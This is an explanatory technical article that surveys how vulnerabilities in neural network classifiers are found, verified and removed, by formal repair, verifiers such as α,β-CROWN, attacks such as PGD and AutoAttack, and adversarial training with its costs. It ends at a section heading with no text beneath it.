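# Removing vulnerabilities from neural networks by formal repair and by adversarial retraining

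## What it means to remove a vulnerability

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training sets using examples. A well-trained network is right on most inputs like those in its training data but wrong on some others, which can look ordinary. The network has a vulnerability if an attacker can find such inputs on purpose or if a wrong output could hurt somebody. Two broad ways of dealing with a vulnerability are adversarial retraining, which continues training on inputs that an attack has altered, and formal repair, which treats some of the weights as unknowns and solves for values under which a stated requirement provably holds.

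In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) tested a version of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, that chooses among nine kinds of object. It labelled 93.6% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 18.6% of a collection of unaltered photographs that commonly fool such classifiers. In one example, it labelled a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. Retraining may well correct that error, but it may not correct errors on other squirrel photographs, and it may cause new errors on images the network used to label correctly. Methods differ mostly in whether they guarantee correcting the known error, correcting similar ones, or preserving behaviour that was already correct.

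### Layers, units and linear pieces

A network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. Most networks in the repair literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a sum z into max(0, z). The unit is on when the sum is positive and passes through unchanged, and off when the sum is negative and the output is zero.

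A ReLU network is non-linear only because its units switch on and off. When the on/off state of every unit is fixed, each unit outputs either its sum or zero, so the network computes a linear function of its input (strictly an affine one, because of the biases). The list of states is called the activation pattern. Inputs that share a pattern make up a linear region. The network computes one linear function on each region, and these functions join at the borders.

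Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example network small enough to compute by hand. It has one input x between −1 and 2, three ReLU units and one output. Unit A is on only when x is below 0. Unit B computes max(0, x) and unit C computes max(0, x − 1). For positive x, the output is C minus B. Between 0 and 1 only B is on, so the output is −x. Between 1 and 2 both B and C are on, so the output is (x − 1) − x, which is always −1.

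If one weight changes so that C computes max(0, 2x − 1), the line on the right becomes x − 1 instead of a constant. The border also moves from 1 to 0.5, because C switches on earlier. A single weight therefore controls both the slope of a piece and where the piece begins, so adjusting it to correct one input can move the border past other inputs. This is the main reason exact repair is hard. Another reason is that n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units, though many never occur.

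### Adversarial examples

A network can classify test images accurately and still misclassify images that are almost identical to them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less harm. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Changes of about 0.06 on the same scale, chosen to cause errors, reduced accuracy to zero.

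Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that linearity is enough to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, each in the direction that raises the sum, shifts the total by ε·m·n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the shift is about 96m, as much as moving 96 of the values from 0 to 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow et al. argue that they are close enough to linear over short distances for the same effect to occur.

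### Properties, counterexamples and local robustness

We need to state how a network should behave before we can say that a fault is gone. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines a property as a set X of inputs paired with a set Y of allowed outputs. The network satisfies the property if every input in X leads to an output in Y. A specification is a list of properties. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y.

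The most common property is local robustness, which requires every input within a given distance of a chosen input to get the same, correct label. For example, a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values, each stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value may change by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), a value of 120 (0.471 after scaling) can end up anywhere from 112 to 128 (0.439 to 0.502). X is the box of all images that such changes can produce, and Y is the set of outputs in which "cat" scores at least as high as each of the nine other classes. Even counting only whole-number values on the original scale, the box holds up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with almost 3,800 digits, and a single mislabelled image is a counterexample.

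The input set X can be a box around an image, but Sotoudeh and Thakur also use the straight line from a clear picture of a digit to a foggy copy of it, so that the property covers every degree of fog in between.

Local robustness concerns one image at a time. Two percentages extend it to a whole test set:

- Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack.
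- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier, a program that can prove properties, has proved local robustness.

The true share of locally robust inputs lies between the share a verifier proves robust and the share that survives an attack, since a verifier can fail to complete a proof and an attack can miss a counterexample. Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, so a figure quoted without its attack gives readers very little information. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested one CIFAR-10 network with three attacks, each limited to changes of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

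With these terms, Boetius and colleagues state repair as an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ), subject to net_θ(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

Here θ denotes the network's weights, and J is the quantity the repair should keep small, such as the training loss or the distance from the old weights. J matters because even a network that answers "cat" to every input satisfies the cat property. A repair's drawdown is the accuracy the network loses on ordinary inputs.

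### The ACAS Xu networks

Many repair experiments use the same family of small networks, a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes them in detail. The 45 networks take up less than 3 MB and replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware.

Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, its speed, and the drone's own speed. Which of the 45 networks is used depends on the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). The network outputs a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a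 strong turn is 3. Every network has six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLU units.

Katz and colleagues checked ten safety properties. Property 8, which later repair work takes up, concerns only the network for a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left". It covers situations where the intruder is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, and both aircraft are fast. The network should then output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. After about eleven hours, the verifier found a counterexample, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations. They proposed retraining the network to fix this.

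Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample shows that the network and the written property conflict, and sometimes it is the property that needs changing.

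These networks have five inputs and 300 units, so results on them are evidence about similar control systems but only weak evidence about image classifiers with thousands of inputs.

### How the field developed

Verification and repair of neural networks started together. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, verified a network with three hidden units that predicted the position of a robot arm. They wanted its output to stay within ±0.35 m but could prove only ±0.575 m. Retraining on suspect inputs found by the verifier narrowed this to ±0.45 m. Research on attacks began separately, with Szegedy and colleagues, who also mixed adversarial examples into the training data, mainly to improve ordinary accuracy. Their attack was slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a one-step method fast enough to run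 throughout training. In 2017 Katz and colleagues verified networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle, and Mądry and colleagues reformulated adversarial training as minimising the loss that the worst allowed change can cause. In 2021 Sotoudeh and Thakur brought guarantees to the repair step itself, with an efficient method for finding new weights that provably meet a specification.

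### Three meanings of "removed"

All of this work is about getting rid of failures, but "the vulnerability has been removed" can mean three quite different things.

Removing a vulnerability can mean changing the network so that it handles every input in a finite list of failures correctly. This guarantees nothing about other inputs, even one that differs from a listed input by a single pixel. The generalisation of the repair, which is how far the correction carries over to similar failures, has to be measured afterwards.

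A proof can show that a network makes no errors on any of the infinitely many inputs in a region, so no attack that stays inside the region can succeed. The proof does not cover inputs outside the region. When Katz and colleagues tested the local robustness of an ACAS Xu network at five inputs, the network was provably safe around one of them at a distance of 0.025 but had a counterexample at 0.05.

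Removing a vulnerability can mean lowering the rate at which attacks on unseen inputs succeed. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. The lower error rate is a large gain if failures happen by chance, but it is worth less against an attacker who can keep trying until an attack works.

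A proof for a region of inputs covers any listed input inside it. Otherwise, claims about listed inputs, regions and failure rates are largely independent. In particular, a lower failure rate does not guarantee that earlier proofs still hold. Pulina and Tacchella found cases where, after they added one training example and retrained the network, their tool could no longer confirm bounds it had previously proved.

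| Family of methods | How it works, in brief | What "removed" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains on inputs altered by an attack against the current network | Attacks on unseen inputs succeed less often |
| Certified training | Trains on a computed upper bound of the worst loss in a region | Attacks succeed less often; nothing goes wrong in those regions where a verifier then completes a proof |
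| Counterexample-guided repair | Alternates between a search for counterexamples and a change of weights | Nothing in the region goes wrong, if the last search is a verifier's and proves the property; otherwise only that the counterexamples found are now right |
| Point repair | Solves for weights that are correct on a finite list | The listed inputs are right |
| Region repair | Solves for weights that are correct throughout a region | Nothing in the region goes wrong |

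Methods called "repair" do not all make the same claim. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ten repair methods, six of which give no guarantee. Those six mostly find and adjust the units or weights that seem responsible for a failure, so the changed network may still fail on the inputs that prompted the repair. Repair also overlaps with adversarial training. Boetius and colleagues count the adversarial training of 2014 as an early form of counterexample-guided repair, since it too alternates between finding failures and training the network to remove them.

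## Finding failures with attacks and verifiers

Every repair method needs failures to correct, a way to check that none are left, or both. Attacks find failures quickly but cannot show that none remain. Verifiers can, but they need much more computation.

Attacks and verifiers both work on the same minimisation problem. Boetius and colleagues give each property a satisfaction function, which computes a number from the network's output. This number, which we can call the margin, is zero or more exactly when the output is allowed. For the cat photograph, it could be the cat score minus the highest of the nine other scores. The property holds if the smallest margin anywhere in the input set X is at least zero. The margin at any single input is an upper limit on that smallest margin, and an attack searches for an input where the margin is negative. A verifier computes a provable lower limit on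 the margin across X. If that limit is zero or more, the property is proved.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the basis of adversarial training. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each input value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. The update is

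xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here L is the training loss for the correct label y, and α is the step size. The weights θ stay fixed. The attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the box of allowed images.
2. Compute the gradient at that point.
3. Move every input value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has left its allowed range back to the nearest end of the range. This is the projection.
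5. Stop if the network now gives a wrong label. Otherwise go back to step 2, and after a set number of steps restart from a new random point.

Suppose a pixel value of 120 may move between 112 and 128, and the attack starts it at 123 with a step size of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the attack clips to 128. The image's other 3,071 values move at the same time. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is the special case that takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

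### Why AutoAttack replaced single attacks

PGD can fail to find adversarial examples even when a network is vulnerable. For example, multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 changes no labels, so the network is as vulnerable as before. But the computed probability of the correct class may now round to exactly 1, which makes the gradient of the usual loss zero, and PGD stays where it started. A badly chosen step size or too few steps can also make a vulnerable network look robust. Researchers who tested their own defences with their own PGD settings therefore often reported robust accuracies that were too high.

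Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to deal with this. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One of these replaces the usual loss with a ratio of score differences, so multiplying the scores by 1,000 has no effect. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's outputs, so it still works when the gradients are useless.

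AutoAttack has no settings to tune for each network, which makes results from different papers comparable. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. Because AutoAttack is a search, it can miss adversarial examples, and a stronger attack may lower the figures again.

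### Exact encodings

A verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs at once. The most direct way to do this is to write the whole network as constraints and use a general-purpose solver to check whether any input breaks the property.

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which means it combines arithmetic with logical case analysis. It looks for values that satisfy the network's linear equations, a rule for each ReLU, and the negation of the property. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds. To save time, Reluplex starts by ignoring the ReLU rules and then fixes violations as it finds them. It splits a ReLU into "on" and "off" cases only when these fixes are not enough.

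Mixed-integer programming uses a variable a for each unit that can only be 0 or 1. If the unit's sum z is known to lie between l (negative) and u (positive), four inequalities describe its output r exactly:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and setting a = 0 forces r = 0. The solver then minimises the margin subject to these constraints. A unit whose sum cannot change sign within the input set is always on or always off, so it does not need a variable a. Tight values of l and u therefore make the problem much smaller.

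Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Given the right activation pattern, a linear program can quickly confirm the counterexample. Finding the pattern is hard, and translating the logic problem 3-SAT into a network shows why. In 3-SAT, we have a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r" and must decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two more units per variable can check that the variable is 0 or 1 and not something in between.

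In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a competition that includes 100 networks encoding 3-SAT formulas. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v hidden units. A method that verified every ReLU network in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. This worst-case result neither proves that running times must grow exponentially nor rules out fast proofs for particular networks. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 formulas, which had up to 100 variables.

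### Bound propagation

A verifier can work through a network layer by layer, computing a range that is guaranteed to contain each unit's value. This is much faster than describing the network exactly, but the ranges are often too wide to prove anything.

A small example shows the difference between the main methods. Take y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 1.5. (The function is simply the absolute value of x, so its true maximum is 1.)

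**Interval arithmetic** tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum by 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because the method doesn't track that both units depend on the same x and are never large together.

**Linear bounds** keep that information by enclosing each unit's output between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining its two end points. With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

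**Splitting** the input range at 0 also works, even with interval arithmetic. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is off and the second is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and the first is at most 1, so y ≤ 1 in both halves.

### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are not always enough by themselves. For example, they cannot prove that y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) satisfies y ≤ 0.6 on the same range, even though its true maximum is 0.5. Bounding y from above now also requires a line that never exceeds the subtracted unit. A line s·z with a slope s between 0 and 1 never exceeds ReLU(z), so it can serve as this bound. The best choice here is s = 0.5, which gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75, which is above 0.6.

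So we split on the state of the first unit. If it is off, x is at most 0, both units output zero and y = 0. If it is on, its output is exactly x, and setting s = 1 for the other unit gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases y is below 0.6, which proves the claim.

Branch and bound automates this. It computes a bound for the whole problem and, if the bound is too weak, splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It drops the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the others until none are left, it finds a counterexample or time runs out. It can split on the range of an input or on the on/off state of a unit. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. Verifiers usually split on units for image networks. Once every unit's state is fixed, the problem is linear and the solver can solve it exactly, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. But the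 number of parts can double with each round of splitting, so success depends on proving most parts early.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, works this way. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the verifier tunes by gradient ascent, and the β stands for extra variables that incorporate the on/off decisions into the bounds. The verifier processes many parts in parallel on a graphics processor. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer programming, with the tuned bounds as l and u.

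### Optimal and early-exit verifiers

If a property fails, it usually fails at many inputs, and verifiers differ in which one they return. Boetius and colleagues call a verifier optimal if it always returns the worst violation, meaning the input with the smallest margin in the whole set. An early-exit verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds. Suppose "dog" beats "cat" by 0.1 on one allowed image and by 3 on another. An early-exit verifier may return either image, but an optimal one must return the second, unless another is even worse, and prove that no image is worse than the one it returns. This proof takes extra time, and in experiments by Boetius and colleagues repair was faster with early-exit verifiers, although the theoretical guarantees that repair will stop are stronger for optimal ones.

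### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP compares verifiers every year on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. α,β-CROWN won. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second and gave no incorrect answers.

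Some results of α,β-CROWN show the current range:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per instance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten safety properties | 116 s | All 186 solved: 139 proved, 47 counterexamples |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness at 1/255 | 100 s | 123 of 200 proved, the rest open |
| Convolutional networks from certified training | – | Local robustness at 2/255 or 8/255 (CIFAR-10) and 1/255 (TinyImageNet) | 6 min on average | Of 60: 27 proved, 11 counterexamples, 22 open |
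| Residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 100 s | Of 200: 127 proved, 33 counterexamples, 40 open |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | Correct label under changes to between one and all 150,528 input values | 20 min on average | All 18 proved |

In 2017, some ACAS Xu properties took days to check, and checks on others never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within two minutes each, and many proofs take about two seconds.

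The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property in the benchmark for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 77 unresolved on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because of how the benchmarks were chosen. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks leave out images that a simple bound can already verify, so verifiers would do better on ordinary test images. The VGG-16 benchmark includes properties that allow only a single pixel to change, and 15 of its 18 proofs took less than half a minute. The other three took about 18 minutes each. These results don't show that verifiers can now prove robustness at 8/255 for ImageNet classifiers in general.

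### What a counterexample or a failed attack establishes

A counterexample is the easiest result to trust, because anybody can run the network on it and check the output. In borderline cases, however, two computers may round differently and produce different labels. The 2026 competition therefore ran every submitted counterexample on one fixed software setup. If the output missed the required threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

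A failed attack shows only that this attack, with this many steps and restarts, found no counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) show that attacks can miss counterexamples that exist, using *SoundnessBench*, a set of 26 small networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. They trained each network to mislabel certain chosen points and resist PGD everywhere else. They then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, as well as AutoAttack. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, which are hard to find because the mislabelled regions around them are tiny. In one network, where each input could change by up to 0.5, the average distance from a planted counterexample to the nearest correctly labelled point was 0.00026.

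This result shows that a network can still have counterexamples after millions of attack steps have failed to find one, so ruling them out requires a proof. It can't be used to estimate how many counterexamples an attack usually misses, because ordinary training doesn't plant them on purpose.

### What a timeout establishes

When a verifier times out, we don't know whether the property holds, so ignoring timeouts can distort comparisons. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks at a distance of 2/255, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each of 10,000 test images. The verifier certified 66.0% of images for the standard network and 60.3% for a wider one, but it timed out on 6.6% and 14.3% respectively. The true share of robust images therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network may well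 be more robust despite its lower certified share.

### What "verified" establishes

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as verified when a counterexample exists. The algorithms behind most verifiers are sound in theory, but their code can contain mistakes, which are hard to notice when no attack can find a counterexample. SoundnessBench exposes such mistakes by using problems with planted counterexamples, so any tool that reports "verified" on one of them must be wrong.

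Zhou and colleagues found errors in three of the four verifiers they tested. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported all nine properties as verified when splitting on units. The error came from a library that both tools use to compute bounds. The library treated the windows of an average-pooling layer (a layer that averages neighbouring values) as non-overlapping, but in this network they overlapped. The developers have since fixed it. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code. The 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, wrongly verified 19 of 20 properties with hidden counterexamples on vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver, but nobody has established the exact cause.

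Marabou had also reported 100% success on the competition's vision transformer benchmark in 2023, but that result was later found to be unsound. In 2026 another tool, ACT, reported that it had verified all 200 instances of the benchmark, in about one second each, while α,β-CROWN verified 123. The competition could not check ACT's claim because almost none of the instances have known counterexamples, so ACT received full points. We should be sceptical of ACT's result, particularly since the tool was penalised for ten answers on other benchmarks.

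Errors are still common. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and solved 3,164 instances, while NeuralSAT gave 94. Some tools also use "verified" for something weaker than a proof. SobolBox reports "verified" when a sampling search finds no violation, which its developer describes as unsound. For large networks, NNV can fall back on a method with only probabilistic guarantees.

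Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs on a computer. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a simple example. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but in single precision, the usual format for neural networks, it comes out as 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can hold. Subtracting before adding gives 1. The result therefore depends on the order of operations, which can vary with the hardware and software.

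Rounding matters most when the proved margin is close to zero, since a tiny error can then change the label. A verifier can allow for rounding in its bounds, as PyRAT does when it runs on a CPU. To catch software bugs, some researchers are building verifiers that output a proof which a separate, simpler program can check. The competition's organisers want to make such proofs compulsory in the long term.

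## Adversarial training: procedure, gains and cost

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence for image classifiers, and it works on networks far too large for a verifier to check. However, it gives no formal guarantee for any particular image, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss over the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image x with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

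minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label and S is the set of allowed changes, for example all changes of at most 8/255 to each colour value. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the maximum loss in an image's box is below 0.69 (ln 2), the correct class always has a probability above one half, so no allowed change can alter the label. But finding that maximum is as hard as verification, so adversarial training uses PGD instead, and the loss that PGD reaches may be well below the maximum.

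### The training loop

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used changes of up to 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of N training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in its box.
3. Run seven PGD steps on each image with the weights held fixed. Seven steps of 2 cover 14 units, and the box is 16 wide, so the attack can get almost anywhere from its starting point.
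4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Update the weights. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) writes this step as θ ← θ − η · (1/N) · Σ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), where η is the learning rate and δᵢ is the change that the attack found for image i.
6. Throw the altered images away and draw the next batch.

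The network trains only on the altered images. These have to be discarded once the weights change, because the attack computed them for the old weights. The attack needs no restarts within a round, since each image gets a new random starting point the next time it is used.

### Convergence of the training loss

Correcting the network on one bad image doesn't always lower the worst loss in the box. Suppose the network has a single weight w and the box contains only two altered images, A with loss 3 − w and B with loss 1 + w. At w = 0 the worst loss is 3, at A. Training on A raises w, say to 0.5, and the worst loss falls to 2.5. If the attack misses A and returns B, training lowers w, say to −0.5, and the worst loss rises to 3.5.

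Danskin's theorem shows that if the attack finds a true maximum and the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at that maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds here, because PGD finds only approximate maxima and ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points.

Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. The loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were similar, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient attacks rarely do much better than PGD, though gradient attacks, including PGD, can miss tiny mislabelled regions like those in SoundnessBench.

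In 2019, Gao, Cai and colleagues proved a stronger result for unusual networks. They showed that gradient descent brings the adversarial training loss close to the lowest achievable worst-case loss if the network is extremely wide, has smooth activation functions and stays near its starting weights. The theorem applies only to the loss on the training images under the attack used in training. It doesn't cover test images, stronger attacks or ReLU networks of ordinary width.

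### TRADES

Many of the best results use a different loss, TRADES. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduces it by splitting the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to push them across. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack, so its natural error was 12.7% and its measured boundary error about 41.5%.

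The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The attack looks for the change to the image that moves the output furthest from that on the clean image. *SORA* (2026) gives ten attack steps and β = 6 as common settings for CIFAR-10.

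Suppose there are only two classes, and a network gives the correct class, "cat", a probability of 0.9 on a clean photograph and 0.6 on the attacked one. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so the total TRADES loss is 0.11 + 6 × 0.23, or about 1.5. A less confident network that gives 0.7 on the clean photograph and 0.6 on the attacked one has a clean loss of 0.36 but a divergence of only 0.02, so its total is lower, at about 0.5. The divergence term does not depend on the label, so only the clean loss penalizes a network that makes the same wrong prediction on both images.

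Raising β should therefore trade ordinary accuracy for robustness, but only up to a point. Wu, Song and colleagues varied β from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Ordinary accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 71.3% with β = 3, then fell slightly to 70.7%. Earlier researchers had found β = 5 best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks used in most CIFAR-10 work.

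### Perturbation size and attack steps

The trainer first chooses how large a change the network should withstand. The usual limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did at least as well against changes smaller than the training limit, but the performance of a network trained on handwritten digits with a limit of 0.3 dropped sharply just beyond that limit. A large limit also requires a large network. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, even though the same networks learned well when trained on ordinary images.

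More attack steps make the training attack stronger, but the gains in robustness shrink quickly. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) varied the number of steps in the last stage of training an ImageNet classifier. One step gave 50.6% robust accuracy under a twenty-step attack, two gave 52.3% and three gave 52.5%. Ordinary accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%.

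### Data and model size

On CIFAR-10, extra data can matter more than any other choice. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real images and images generated by a diffusion model. With only real images, the model reached 77.2% ordinary accuracy and 56.9% under a forty-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every real one, drawn from a pool of 50 million, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well.

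Larger networks help if there is enough data to train them. Wang and colleagues found that their "huge" transformer beat their "large" one by only 0.2 points of robust accuracy when they trained both on the standard ImageNet data, about 1.3 million images. With about 13 million images, the difference was 2.2 points.

A network can also be too large for the compute available to train it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a WideResNet with 79 million parameters using the same amount of compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network processed more images during training and reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point higher than the larger network.

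### Fine-tuning an existing network

People who want to remove a vulnerability usually have a trained network already. Adversarial fine-tuning runs the adversarial training loop starting from that network's weights. This takes less computation than training from scratch but, like any retraining, can cause new errors.

Wang and colleagues' comparison with earlier ImageNet networks gives a rough idea of the saving. A ConvNeXt-L (a modern convolutional network) that started from pre-trained weights processed 128 million images during adversarial training and reached 77.0% ordinary and 57.7% robust accuracy. Another ConvNeXt-L, which started from scratch and processed three times as many, reached 78.0% and 58.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the networks' first layers differ and the image counts exclude pre-training. Still, the pre-trained network achieved most of the robustness with about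 a third of the adversarial training images.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned networks that were already partly robust. They first trained on small images (112 by 112 pixels) with one-step attacks, which gave 68.5% ordinary and 39.3% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning for another 20 passes through the data, with full-size images and three-step attacks, raised these to 73.0% and 52.5%. The fine-tuning used about 60% as much computation as the first stage, and lengthening the first stage by the same amount of computation was much less effective.

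### The cost of the attack steps

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so adversarial training with K steps makes K + 1 times as many passes as ordinary training, or eight times as many with seven steps.

The increase in arithmetic is somewhat smaller. Bartoldson and colleagues count the work in units of one forward pass. An ordinary backward pass costs about two units, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the values inside the network. An attack needs no gradients for the weights, so its backward pass costs about one. Ordinary training therefore costs 3 units per batch, and PGD training costs 2K + 3, or 23 units for ten steps. TRADES with ten steps costs 27:

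- 20 for the attack steps
- 1 for the clean output that the attack compares against
- 2 for the forward passes in the loss, one on clean images and one on attacked images
- 4 for a backward pass through both

TRADES therefore needs nine times as much computation per batch as ordinary training. Robust training also benefits from larger networks and datasets, which multiply the computation further. Training the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

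### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

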